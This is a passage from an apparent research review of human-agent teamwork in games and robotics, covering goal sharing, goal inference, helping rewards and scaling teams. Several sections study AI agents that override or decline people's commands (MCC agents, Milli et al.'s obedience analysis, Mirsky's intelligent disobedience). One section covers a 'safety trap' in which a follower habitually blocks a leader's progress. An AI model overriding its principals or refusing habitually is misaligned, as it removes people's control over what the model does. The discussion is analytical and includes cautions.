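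When an MCC agent accepts a person's command, it keeps the location but replaces the requested event with its own choice of what to do there. The requested event also has no effect on whether the agent accepts the command. According to the paper's appendix, both the selector and the action network receive a command only as a mark in one of the 144 cells, so the agent cannot distinguish a request to attack the dragon from a request to wait beside it.

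People can therefore steer where an agent goes, but not what it does there. They also can't be sure it will go, since it declined about a quarter of the top players' commands and almost two-fifths of those from the less skilled group. The reported response rates don't measure how often agents did what people asked.

Several reasons support this design. The 144 cells and 103 units give 14,832 possible combinations of place and event, and Gao and colleagues considered it impractical to write a separate reward for every kind of event. The agents also fought better than people, so a player who sends one to the right place may do well to let it decide the details. Finally, the experiments with α showed that agents can lose games by following commands too closely.

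Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give a more general argument for letting agents depart from orders. In their model, a person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order, and a robot tries to work out the person's preferences from the orders so far. They define the robot's autonomy advantage as

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(person's order)]

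where R is the value to the person. A robot that always obeys has Δ = 0. If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot never has a negative Δ, and it gains an advantage over an obedient robot whenever the person is not perfectly rational.

The argument depends on the quality of the model. Suppose that 80% of a player's orders are right and worth 10 points each, and the rest are worth nothing. An obedient agent averages 8 points per order. Another agent corrects half of the wrong orders but also overrides 5% of the right ones and earns nothing on those. It averages 0.8 × 0.95 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 8.6. If it overrides 20% of the right orders, its average falls to 7.4, which is worse than the obedient agent's.

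Milli and colleagues show that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about will obey less than it should and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. They recommend that, while such models remain unreliable, designers make robots too obedient rather than not obedient enough.

MCC agents judge every command by the same game rewards and do not try to infer what a person wants, so the case for letting them override people is strong only if the people want what those rewards measure. The test participants had been told and paid to win, but other players may have different aims. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 30 players of the same game for *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* and found that a high personal score was a more popular goal than victory. A player might also want to practise a difficult attack, and would gain little from an agent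 that came to the right place but did something else.

#### Refusing openly

An agent can openly depart from an order. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) compares a good artificial teammate to a guide dog that refuses to lead its handler into traffic. The paper describes five steps for such an agent. The agent keeps track of a standing aim, such as the handler's safety. It then works out the immediate aim of the command, works out the plan behind the command, and checks whether that plan conflicts with either aim. If it does, the agent suggests an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the command.

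MCC has no way to suggest or ask. A meta-command has no field for a refusal or a reason, so a player whose request goes unanswered can't easily tell whether the agent disagreed, was busy or misunderstood. Mirsky warns that an override can damage trust if it seems wrong to the person, even when the outcome is good. Mirsky's paper therefore recommends starting with teams whose members fully share a mission, setting clear limits on what the agent may decide, and leaving ultimate control with human designers.

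Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked people to rate robots' replies to unsafe requests. In one written scenario, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. Participants most trusted refusals that offered an alternative, such as fetching a dolly to move the crate. They only read about robots, so the finding may not apply to a fast game, where even a short explanation can distract.

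An agent can also refuse habitually if its reward encourages refusal. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a leader proposes actions and a follower obeys or refuses. The follower earns 1 point for each harmful action it blocks and loses 1 for blocking a harmless one, but earns nothing when the leader reaches the goal. This can reward the follower for staying in a "safety trap", a set of situations in which the leader is never harmed but can never reach the goal, while the follower keeps earning points by blocking harmful actions. Hornig and Mirsky show that perfect players avoid the trap whenever the goal can be reached from the start, but real agents make mistakes and may not avoid it. MCC agents have no such incentive, because refusing a command earns them nothing in itself.

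#### Letting people choose the action

Later systems give people more say over the action. *Adaptive Command* (2025) presents a system for the strategy game StarCraft II that lets players discuss their opening plan with a language model. The model recommends a strategy, and the player accepts it or asks for alternatives. The player makes the decision, but the discussion takes time, and players have more of it at the start of a match than in the middle of a 20-second plan.

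Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *F.A.C.U.L.*, built a companion for a shooting game that accepts spoken commands during play. A player can say "take cover behind that tree", which specifies both an action and a target. The system works in four steps:

1. It turns the speech into text.
2. A small language model splits the text into actions and targets. If its confidence is low, a larger model takes over, as happened with 402 of 2,550 test commands.
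3. The system searches the game's list of objects for the target, taking into account the player's position and the direction they are facing.
4. The companion carries out the action by following a behaviour tree, a set of rules written by programmers.

The complete system interpreted 87.2% of commands correctly, with an average delay of about 0.6 seconds. Wei and colleagues then asked 24 regular players to compare it with random human teammates, a companion controlled from a menu of fixed commands, and playing alone. The players preferred the spoken system for interaction with teammates, accuracy in carrying out commands and efficient teamwork. They had all used it before, so they may have favoured it more than other players would. The study did not compare win rates.

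The companion can follow commands because programmers have written a routine for each basic action. This avoids MCC's problem of rewarding thousands of different events, but it limits the companion to those actions. A learned policy that follows both parts of a command would need training on both. The robots that accept six kinds of instruction show that this is possible for a single machine.

None of these later studies repeats the test of MCC with several people and several learning agents. The 2024 study by Gao's group paired one person with four agents, and they did not exchange commands. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tested two people with one agent, but banned talking in order to study coordination without messages. The 2023 results are therefore still the main evidence on exchanging goals in a larger mixed team.

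### Telling only the leader

Sharing a goal with everyone can cause confusion if people and agents interpret it differently. Suppose two robots have to push a box to "the green cylinder" in a room with two green cylinders. If each robot looks for the goal with its own camera, they may choose different cylinders and push against each other.

*CoLF* (Despature, Shibata and Matsubara, 2026) avoids this by giving the goal to only one robot. In Hughes and Habli's classification of teams, this is "designated" leadership, in which one member leads throughout. MCC is closer to "distributed" leadership, because several members can propose goals at once.

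The CoLF leader knows the positions of the box and the goal. The follower knows the position of the box, its own movement, and the leader's relative position and direction, but not the goal. To help it cooperate, Despature and colleagues also train it to predict the leader's next action, a_L, from its own observation, o_F. The follower's training minimises its usual loss plus λ times

L = −E[log q(a_L | o_F)]

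where q is the probability that the follower gives to the action the leader takes, and λ = 0.03. This resembles the prediction task in Cross-Environment Co-Play, except that the follower predicts its partner's action instead of the next state of the world.

The researchers compared CoLF with a version of MAPPO in which both robots knew the goal. They counted a simulated trial as a success if the centre of the box ended within 0.75 metres of the centre of the cylinder; the closest possible distance was 0.59 metres. With one cylinder, CoLF succeeded in 76% of trials and MAPPO in 71%, a small difference compared with the variation between training runs. With two cylinders, CoLF succeeded in 79% and MAPPO in 29%. Without the prediction task, CoLF succeeded in 34%, so withholding the goal from the follower was not enough by itself.

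Tests with two four-legged robots gave a similar result. Across five arrangements of chairs, boxes and other landmarks, CoLF succeeded in 24 of 25 trials and MAPPO in 11. The difference was largest with several chairs of different colours, where CoLF succeeded in all five trials and MAPPO in one.

A person who wants to change the goal would need to tell only the leader, and there would be no competing commands. But the method depends on the leader understanding the goal correctly. The experiments assume that it does, and a follower that doesn't know the goal can't notice a mistake. The method also suits tasks in which the partners stay close together. A robot pushing a box with a partner can observe where the partner is and how the box moves, but a player at the far end of the Honor of Kings map may learn about an attack on the dragon too late to help.

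CoLF has so far worked only with two robots, and its networks would need a different number of inputs for a larger team. The goal stayed the same throughout each trial, and no people took part. A person could in principle take the leader's place, but the follower has learned to anticipate another robot, and people may push in ways it has never encountered.

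## What should an agent do when people's goals are hidden or differ from its own?

People don't always tell an agent what they want. A cook who wants tomato soup may walk to the tomatoes without saying anything, and a player in the middle of a fight may have no time to send a signal. The agent can still learn something about their goals from what they do. Once it has estimated a person's goal, it has to decide whether to help, which is harder when that goal isn't one the agent is rewarded for.

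### Estimating a goal from actions

The standard tool is Bayes' rule. If a person takes actions a₁ to aₙ in states s₁ to sₙ, the probability that their goal is g is proportional to

P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g)

Here P(g) is the agent's estimate of the probability of goal g before the person does anything, and each of the other factors is the probability that someone with goal g would act as the person did. Dividing this product by its sum over all goals makes the probabilities add up to 1. A goal-conditioned policy can supply the action probabilities.

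Suppose that 30% of people want tomato soup and 70% want onion soup. A person who wants tomato soup steps towards the tomatoes 80% of the time, and a person who wants onion soup does so 20% of the time. The probability that a person wants tomato soup and steps towards the tomatoes is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that a person wants onion soup and does so is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. After one step towards the tomatoes, the probability that the person wants tomato soup is therefore 0.24/0.38, or 63%. It rises to 87% after a second step and 96% after a third. If the onions and tomatoes were in the same corner, a step towards them would be equally likely under both goals, and the estimate would stay at 30%.

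The agent can wait until it is more certain before acting on the most likely goal. Suppose adding a tomato to the pot is worth 10 points if the person wants tomato soup and −20 if it spoils their onion soup, while fetching a clean dish is worth 4 points either way. After one step, the probability of tomato soup is 0.63, so adding a tomato is worth 0.63 × 10 − 0.37 × 20 = −1.1 points on average. The agent should fetch the dish, even though tomato soup is more likely. After two steps, adding a tomato is worth 6.2 points on average, so the agent should add it.

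Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, combine this kind of inference with policies trained in advance. They describe a partner's goal as a set of weights on known rewards. In their version of StarCraft, one reward is for keeping friendly units healthy and another is for damaging the enemy, so a partner can be anything from cautious to aggressive. Their method, STUN, has three steps:

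1. Before the game, the researchers train simulated partners with randomly chosen weights. They also train a goal-conditioned policy that receives the weights and learns to help a partner who has them.
2. During the game, the algorithm compares the unknown partner's actions with recorded actions of partners whose rewards it knows.
3. It passes its estimate of the weights to the policy, which needs no further training.

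In the second step, the algorithm estimates how likely a partner with reward R would be to take action a after observation o:

P(o, a | R) ∝ Σⱼ K((o, a), (oⱼ, aⱼ)) K_R(R, Rⱼ) / Σₗ K_R(R, Rₗ)

The functions K and K_R measure similarity, and j and l run over the recorded examples. Among examples from partners with rewards like R, the result is roughly the share that resemble what the unknown partner just did. The algorithm can therefore consider many possible rewards without training a policy for each. The estimate has to be right on average, and the paper also proves that using only the most likely reward doesn't guarantee the best policy, for much the same reason as in the soup example.

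On one StarCraft map with 11 kinds of partner, STUN's average reward was 2.31, compared with 2.07 for the best agent with a fixed style and 1.80 for the best agent trained for many different partners but without inference. In a simpler chase game, partners changed their goals every 20 epochs (rounds of play), and STUN took 5 to 10 epochs to adjust.

All the partners were programs, and STUN can only find goals that fit the rewards its designers listed. STUN would represent a person who wants to practise a particular manoeuvre as some mixture of caution and aggression. A more basic difficulty is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A player who stays away from the enemy may be cautious, or may be waiting for help to attack.

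### Following a goal that keeps changing

Goals can also change while the agent is still working them out. *ColorGrid* (Risukhin, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tests this with two agents that collect blocks of three colours on a 32 by 32 grid. Blocks of one colour earn points and the others lose points, and the colour that earns points changes about once every 48 steps. The "leader", which stands in for a person, always knows the current colour, and the "follower" has to infer it from what the leader collects.

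The researchers trained followers with a standard algorithm and three different reward settings.

| Points for the right colour | Points for a wrong colour | Average value of a random block | What the follower learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −1 | +0.67 | To collect every block |
| +2 | −1 | 0 | To collect the right colour often, with some mistakes |
| +1 | −1 | −0.33 | To avoid all blocks |

In the last setting, a follower that picks the right colour with probability p scores an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 per block, so collecting gains points on average if it is more than 50% sure. But early in training it can only guess, which loses points, and it apparently learned to stop collecting before it had learned to watch the leader. This is worrying for real assistants because many jobs also have a few helpful actions and many harmful ones.

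An untrained follower that always went to the nearest block of the colour the leader last collected did better than all the trained followers. Its rule is wrong after every change of goal until the leader picks up another block. The comparison used only one training run per setting, so the exact scores are uncertain.

Even when Risukhin and colleagues told both agents the right colour, ordinary training ended with a combined score of about −1. The score reached 48.8 when the researchers introduced the penalty for wrong colours gradually and also trained the agents to predict the right colour. An agent may therefore fail to help because it never learned to collect anything, a problem that better inference would not fix.

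### Working out who is on which team

With several people or agents in view, a newcomer may also need to know who is working with whom. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition*, infer the teams and their goals together. They train one policy that receives a possible team and a possible goal as inputs. To score a hypothesis about team T and goal g, they add up the logarithms of the probabilities that this policy gives to the members' observed actions:

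S(T, g) = Σₜ Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | state, T, g, earlier teammates' actions)

This is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form, with all hypotheses equally likely at the start. In the test, four agents formed two teams, and each team stacked blocks in its own workspace. There were six ways to assign the agents to the two workspaces and 1,092 possible goals per team, which makes 6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784 hypotheses.

A combination's score is the sum of the two teams' scores, so the algorithm can rule out many combinations without checking each one. Suppose it has found a combination that scores −7. If the two teams' best goals under another assignment of agents score −6 and −9, no combination under that assignment can score above −15, and the algorithm can discard all 1.2 million of them at once. To list the ten best hypotheses at the last step, it had to build only ten complete combinations. The whole process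 ran 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast as an exhaustive search.

The algorithm's final answer was right in every trial, but it often needed nearly the whole task to reach it. It identified the teams after an average of 1.6 steps and the goals after 6.4, in trials that averaged 7 steps. When some of the agents' actions were random, it needed up to 7.2 steps out of 8.4. An assistant that waited for certainty would have little left to do, which is another reason to begin with actions that are useful under several goals. The evidence is limited to five trials at each level of randomness, in which the observer could see everything and the teams couldn't get in each other's way.

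### Deciding whether to cooperate at all

Knowing a teammate's goal doesn't settle whether to work with them. Most research on ad hoc teamwork assumes that cooperation is always the best choice, but *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, by Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), studies tasks in which it sometimes isn't. It defines the goals that are worthwhile for an agent as

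G* = G_agent ∩ (G_teammates ∪ G_solo)

where G_agent contains the goals that earn the agent a reward, G_teammates those that earn at least one teammate a reward, and G_solo those that one agent can achieve alone. A goal is therefore worthwhile if it earns the agent a reward and the agent can either reach it alone or expect help.

Suppose an agent earns rewards for apples and oranges, and its teammate earns rewards for oranges and plums. One agent can pick a small fruit, but a large fruit takes two.

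| Fruit | Rewards the agent? | Can one agent pick it? | Rewards the teammate? | Worthwhile for the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small apple | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large apple | Yes | No | No | No |
| Large orange | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large plum | No | No | Yes | No |

The researchers assume that goals requiring cooperation always earn more, so the agent should go for the large orange. It can go wrong by helping with the plum, which earns it nothing, or by waiting beside the large apple for a teammate who has no reason to come. It can also cooperate too little by settling for the small apple when the large orange is available.

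The paper's method, GRILL, separates choosing a fruit from the skill of collecting it. Every agent can walk to an apple in the same way, but whether an apple is the right choice depends on who else is there. Training therefore has two stages.

**Stage 1: learning how to reach goals.** The researchers record agents that follow simple programmed rules and cut the recordings into segments, each showing the pursuit of one goal. An encoder network gives each segment a label, ĝ, without being told the real goal. One decoder uses the label to predict the actions in the segment, and another uses it to predict how the segment ends. Training minimises

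λLₐ + (1 − λ)Lₒ

where Lₐ is the error in predicting the actions, Lₒ is the error in predicting the final observation, and λ sets the balance between them. Segments that pursue the same goal should end up with the same label, because that makes both predictions easier. The researchers then keep only the action decoder, which serves as a goal-conditioned policy.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains a second policy to choose a goal label based on the current observation. The action decoder then carries out the choice.

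The agent sees a noisy cue about its teammate's goals, so it doesn't have to infer them from scratch. The cue for each goal is 1 if the teammate earns a reward for it and 0 if not, plus random noise with a variance of 0.05. With that much noise, an agent that assumed the teammate had a goal whenever the cue was above 0.5 would be wrong only about 1% of the time. A variant of GRILL called GRILL-M also learns to predict the teammate's actions, which helped much more when the cue was noisier or missing. Its average return in the fruit game was 5.5% higher than GRILL's with the normal variance of 0.05, 95% higher with a variance of 1 and 143% higher with no cue.

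Taylor-Davies and colleagues compared GRILL with a standard learning algorithm and two methods that model the teammate. In the fruit game, GRILL earned clearly higher returns than the others whether the two agents shared all, some or none of their goals. It chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time, never pursued useless ones and almost never waited for help that wouldn't come. But it cooperated too little when the agents had goals in common, and slightly less than the other methods did.

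The other game had four corner tiles and a central tile. A corner was worth 1 point to an agent that wanted it, but both agents had to reach it together. An agent could reach the central tile alone for 0.2 points. All methods did similarly well when the agents shared goals. When they shared none, agents trained with each method sometimes headed for a corner in vain, and those trained with the standard algorithm chose the central tile less than 30% of the time. The cue was usually clear enough to rule out being joined. Some caution about giving up on a teammate is still reasonable, since a corner is the better choice if the chance of being joined is above 20%.

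The experiments used one simulated teammate and no people. A person also gives no numerical cue, so an agent would have to infer similar information or get it from a command. GRILL maximises the agent's own reward, so when a person's goal earns the agent no reward, the agent learns not to help. That may be sensible for a fellow worker but not for an assistant.

### Rewarding the agent only for what it adds

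An assistant needs some reward for the person's success. In their 2024 study of Honor of Kings, Gao and colleagues took the four personal goals that players named most often: a high performance score, taking part in team fights, "highlights" such as defeating several opponents in quick succession, and collecting resources. The obvious approach is to add a reward for these goals to the agent's usual reward:

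J = E[G + αG_H]

where G is the return for playing the game well, G_H is the return for the person's goals and α sets the balance.

People achieve much of what they want by themselves, which is a problem if an agent is rewarded for their success. Suppose a player earns 8 points towards their goals with an agent that ignores them, 10 with one that helps and 5 with one that gets in the way. If the agent receives the player's points, it gets 8 even when it ignores the player, and it may learn that whatever it was doing at the time was useful. If it receives the player's points minus 8, it gets 0 for ignoring the player, 2 for helping and −3 for getting in the way.

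Reinforcement learning from human gain, or RLHG, uses this idea in two stages:

1. The original agent plays many games with a human proxy, a network trained to imitate people. A value network learns to estimate how much the proxy will achieve from each situation, V₀(s). This is the baseline.
2. A copy of the agent continues training. For each action, the algorithm calculates the gain, Δ = G_H − V₀(s). Another network learns the average size of the gain when it is positive, Δ̂(s). The agent's update then uses A + α(Δ − Δ̂), where A is the usual advantage for playing the game and α = 2.

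If the baseline is 8 points and a helpful agent typically adds 1.5, an action that leads to 10 points counts as 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. An action that leads to 8 points counts as −1.5, so adding nothing is worse than average. Half the training games include the human proxy and half have only agents, so that the agent doesn't forget how to win.

The argument about credit isn't quite complete. The simpler method also uses an advantage, which already subtracts the person's expected return with the current agent. In the basic theory of policy gradients, subtracting another amount that depends only on the situation doesn't change the average update. The extra subtraction can still matter in practice, because the estimates are noisy and the algorithm limits the size of each update. The case for RLHG therefore depends more on its results than on the theory.

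In simulation, both methods helped the human proxy achieve its goals, but agents trained with the simpler method followed the proxy for the whole game and won far fewer matches. RLHG agents also followed the proxy more than the original agents did, but their win rate fell only slightly.

Gao and colleagues then tested RLHG with 30 experienced players, 15 from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. Each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates, without knowing whether they were the original agents or RLHG agents.

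| Average result | Top 1%, original agents | Top 1%, RLHG agents | Top 30%, original agents | Top 30%, RLHG agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Player's performance score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources collected | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Overall preference, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

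Players did better on all four personal goals with RLHG agents and clearly preferred them, but they won less often. The percentages are consistent with an equal split of 150 matches per agent in each group. With that many matches, differences of 4 or 5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The drop in win rate is probably real, though, because it also appeared over 10,000 simulated games, and an agent's own hero misses out on a benefit when the agent leaves a monster for the player to defeat.

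The simpler method's win rate was so low that the study didn't test it with people. The human results therefore show that people liked agents trained to help them, but not whether measuring gains was the reason.

RLHG also rewards the same four goals for every player. Its network adapts to how a person plays, but its training doesn't reward it for detecting that a particular person doesn't care about highlights, and the person can't tell it. The researchers did add one possible control, a threshold on the agent's estimate of how well the match is going. The agent helps with personal goals only when the estimate is above the threshold. In simulation, a higher threshold led to more wins and less help, so players who care more about winning could choose a higher one.

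### Agents with different social preferences

In the cases so far, the agent's reward has depended on its own success, the person's, or both. In many groups, each member would gain by leaving the effort to others, even though everyone does better if all contribute. Researchers call these situations mixed-motive because the members' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that care to different degrees about how rewards are divided. They borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation. For agent i, with reward rᵢ and an average reward r̄ for the rest of the group, the division of rewards is an angle:

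θ = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets the same as the others on average and 90° if the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle, θ*, and learns to maximise

U = rᵢ − w|θ* − θ|

where w sets how much the division matters. If an agent earns 3 and the others average 1, the angle is about 18°. An agent with a target of 45° then loses w times the difference of 27°. This differs from simply adding other agents' rewards to its own, because an agent with a 45° target dislikes getting less than the others as well as getting more.

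The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, which played two games in groups of five. In HarvestPatch, agents collect apples, and a patch never grows back once an agent takes its last apple. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. In some populations all agents had the same target angle, and in others their targets varied around an average. The table gives the group's total return and, in brackets, an equality score, which is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

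| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |

Agents that cared only about others earned the most in HarvestPatch, but their earnings were divided very unequally. Even when every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agents have to eat them, and in every group a few took that role. The total return doesn't show this inequality, which matters if a person is among those who get nothing. In a mixed population with an average of 75°, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and started before the apples ran out.

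McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse preferences help, but their evidence doesn't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of the average preference. They didn't test a population in which every agent had a target of 75°. The diverse and uniform populations had the same average only at 45°, where the differences in total return were small compared with the variation between runs. The games also had no human players.

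Mixed preferences may be more useful as a source of training partners. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) found in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that mixed preferences produce varied behaviour in several social dilemma games, and that an agent trained to respond to this variety copes better with new partners in some situations.

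### When people can use agents to avoid contributing

An agent that always does what its user wants may also help the user take advantage of everyone else. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, explore this with a simulation. In their game, five players can each pay 1 into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by r and divides it equally among all five, including those who paid nothing. If N of the other four players contribute, a player's payoff is

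- r(N + 1)/5 − 1 for contributing
- rN/5 for not contributing

With r = 3, contributing adds 0.6 to a player's own share and costs 1, so each player does better by keeping the money. But each player gains 2 if all five contribute and 0 if no one does. This conflict exists whenever r is between 1 and 5.

The simulation replaces some of a player's four neighbours with AI agents and compares three rules for them.

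When agents always contribute, players benefit from those contributions but still do better by not contributing themselves. They begin to contribute only when r reaches about 5, as they would without any agents.

**Players control the agents.** When r is below this threshold, players make the agents contribute but don't contribute themselves. With r = 3 and four agents, a player gets 3 × 4/5 = 2.4 by not contributing and 2 by contributing.

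**Agents copy the player.** Now a player who contributes gets contributions in return. If a share ρ of the neighbours are agents, contributing pays when

r ≥ 5/(4ρ + 1)

The threshold is 5 with no agents among the four neighbours and 1.67 with two. With four it is 1, so the conflict disappears.

The second result depends on each agent in the simulation bearing the cost of its own contributions, much as a self-driving car that lets someone merge makes its own passengers wait. If players bore that cost for the agents they control, each contribution would bring them 0.6 and cost them 1, so they would tell the agents not to contribute either. Control didn't make the players more selfish than they were without agents; it only let them profit from the agents' contributions.

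The simulation in Hintze and Adami's published study contains no people. Its 1,024 "players" are probabilities of contributing that evolve over 10,000 generations, with higher-scoring players leaving more copies and occasional random mutations. The AI agents follow fixed rules and do not learn. Kish (2026) nevertheless claims in *Can AI make society less selfish?*, Michigan State University's announcement of the study, that AI agents "override natural human greed". Hintze and Adami acknowledge that emotions, social norms and biases also affect what people do, and they suggest using reinforcement learning to study agents that adapt.

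An experiment with real people had more hopeful results. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that groups contributed more and succeeded more often when participants let an artificial agent play for them, though the effect was weaker in groups that combined people and agents. The two findings are compatible because these participants handed over their own decision, whereas the simulated players kept theirs and also controlled their neighbours.

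To copy a person, an agent first has to know what the person is doing, and Hintze and Adami assume that it always does. If each agent instead misread the player one time in five and so did the opposite of what the player did, the same model would give a threshold of 5/(4ρ × 0.6 + 1). With two agents among the four neighbours, this is 2.27 instead of 1.67. These mistakes therefore remove some of the incentive to contribute, and a person who did contribute sometimes gets nothing back for it.

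## What changes when the team grows?

Suppose that strangers in a kitchen come in six types, each with its own conventions. A cook who works in a pair has 6 possible partners. A cook in a team of five has four teammates, who can form 126 combinations of types, and a cook in a team of ten has nine teammates, who can form 2,002. For m teammates of k types, the number of combinations is

(k + m − 1)! / (m! × (k − 1)!)

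With k = 6 and m = 4, this is 9!/(4! × 5!) = 126. If it also matters which teammate fills the pots and which one serves, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 arrangements of four teammates and about 10 million of nine.

This growth makes it harder to train with a partner population. In 120,000 practice games, an agent in a pair can play 20,000 with each type of partner. An agent in a team of five meets each combination of teammate types about 950 times, and one in a team of ten about 60 times. As with the watchful cook in the loop, the task is easier if an agent can pick out the few things that matter about its teammates.

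### Several trained agents among strangers

Researchers studying ad hoc teamwork usually train a single agent, but in a larger team an engineer may control several members. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a warehouse where lifting a box takes three robots. Company A can train its own robots together but cannot control the company B robots working beside them. In the paper's formal problem, a random draw before each episode determines how many members are controlled agents and which uncontrolled agents fill the other places. The aim is to maximise the average return over these draws.

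Company A could train one robot to work with strangers and then install copies of it in the others. A small game shows why this can fail. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Strangers choose 1 with probability 1/3. An agent that joins two strangers wins 4/9 of the time whatever it does, so it may well learn always to choose 1. Two copies of that agent would never win. Even the best policy to copy, which chooses 1 with probability 1/3, wins only 4/9 of the time. If the two controlled agents split the roles instead, so that one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, they win whenever the stranger chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time. (The paper prints 2/9 for this policy, evidently a slip, since it presents the policy as the better one.)

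The paper's algorithm, Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling (POAM), works as follows:

1. As in Cross-Environment Co-Play, a network condenses the agent's history in the episode into a list of numbers, e.
2. During training, two decoder networks use e to predict what the teammates observe, o, and what they do, a. They minimise ‖ô − o‖² − log p(a), where ô is the predicted observation and p(a) is the probability that the network gave to the teammates' real actions.
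3. The agent's policy receives e along with its current observation.
4. All controlled agents share one policy network, which learns only from their own actions. The critic also learns from the strangers' experience. The strangers start out more competent, so their play shows the critic early on what good situations are worth.

Wang and colleagues tested POAM in a chase with three predators and in four StarCraft battles with up to ten units on the agents' side. The unfamiliar teammates came from teams trained with five other algorithms. POAM had the best final return on three of the five tasks. In the battles of 8 against 9 and 10 against 11, a version without the decoders used to model teammates learned more slowly but reached about the same level. The 10 against 11 battle had the largest team in the study, so the results show no sign that modelling teammates becomes more valuable as teams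 grow. Copies of an agent trained alone among unfamiliar teammates did well on some tasks and poorly on others.

POAM did worse with uncontrolled agents from new training runs than with familiar ones, but still better than the version without decoders. The controlled agents were identical and could not communicate. Each task had a fixed team size, so only the mix of controlled and uncontrolled agents varied. The uncontrolled agents were all programs. Training requires a record of every teammate's observations and actions over millions of steps, so a team that included people would need proxies for them.

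### Adding members without retraining

A fleet of robots may gain or lose members after training. If the robots all use the same network, a new robot can run a copy of it, although sharing a network somewhat limits how much each robot can specialise. When each robot has its own network instead, there is no network trained for the new robot.

*Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Scalable Collaboration* proposes a compromise called SHPPO. The agents share everything except one layer of the policy network, and another shared network generates that layer for each agent:

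1. An encoder reads the agent's observation and its memory of the episode, and produces the mean and spread of a normal distribution.
2. The program draws a short list of numbers, l, from this distribution. The list represents the agent's current style of play.
3. A decoder turns l into the layer's weights w and bias b. If x is the layer's input, its output is wx + b.

A newcomer gets its own layer as soon as it starts to observe the battle, and every agent's layer can change as the battle develops. The encoder learns to minimise

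−V + λₑH − λ_dD

where V is an estimate of the team's return, H is the average entropy of the agents' distributions and D is the average distance between their styles. Lowering H makes each agent's style more definite, and raising D makes the styles more different.

Guo and colleagues trained agents in StarCraft battles of 8 against 9 identical units, then changed the team sizes without further training. They fixed the number of units each agent could observe, so the size of the network's input stayed the same. The table gives the share of battles won.

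| Battle | SHPPO | Separate networks (HAPPO) | One shared network (MAPPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 against 9, as in training | 85.5% | 81.0% | 65.2% |
| 6 against 7 | 17.5% | 2.5% | 15.7% |
| 7 against 8 | 42.5% | 2.5% | 37.1% |
| 10 against 11 | 70.2% | 0.0% | 42.5% |

To enlarge the HAPPO team, the researchers gave each newcomer a copy of a randomly chosen agent's network. This failed completely, probably because two agents then played the same role, which the others had never dealt with before. All methods did badly with six units, in part because one extra enemy matters more to a smaller team.

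SHPPO's advantage over shared networks is less certain. In the battle of 10 against 11, its results varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs, and another algorithm with a shared network won 68.1% of battles. Guo and colleagues also used a map with three kinds of unit, where specialised layers ought to help most. In five of six new line-ups, SHPPO and MAPPO won about equally often, and in the sixth, MAPPO won 95.1% of battles and SHPPO 82.5%. No test added or removed more than two members on the agents' side, far fewer than in a jump from ten agents to a hundred.

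### An agent that steers the team

An agent that shares a kitchen with two people has to fit in with each of them and with the way they already work together. Sheng and Paleja argue in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that training with more kinds of partner is not enough for this. Their method, Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS), trains an agent to move the whole team towards better ways of working. Unlike a goal map, which lets people steer the agent, IBTS has the agent steer the team and gives people no input for steering the agent.

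**The influence reward.** IBTS begins with a pool of five simulated teams. In larger teams, a useful action may bring points only after several teammates have done their part, so agents struggle to discover it. In Pipeline, a kitchen where three cooks must pass items along a line, a team trained with MAPPO scored 68% less than a simple hand-written passing routine. IBTS therefore also rewards cooks for actions that prompt a teammate to do something useful.

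At each step, the algorithm finds the "salient" action, which is the one expected to make the biggest change to where cooks and objects are and who is holding what. In a team of n cooks, cook i then receives

r_inf = (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ max(qᵢⱼ − ωⱼ, 0)

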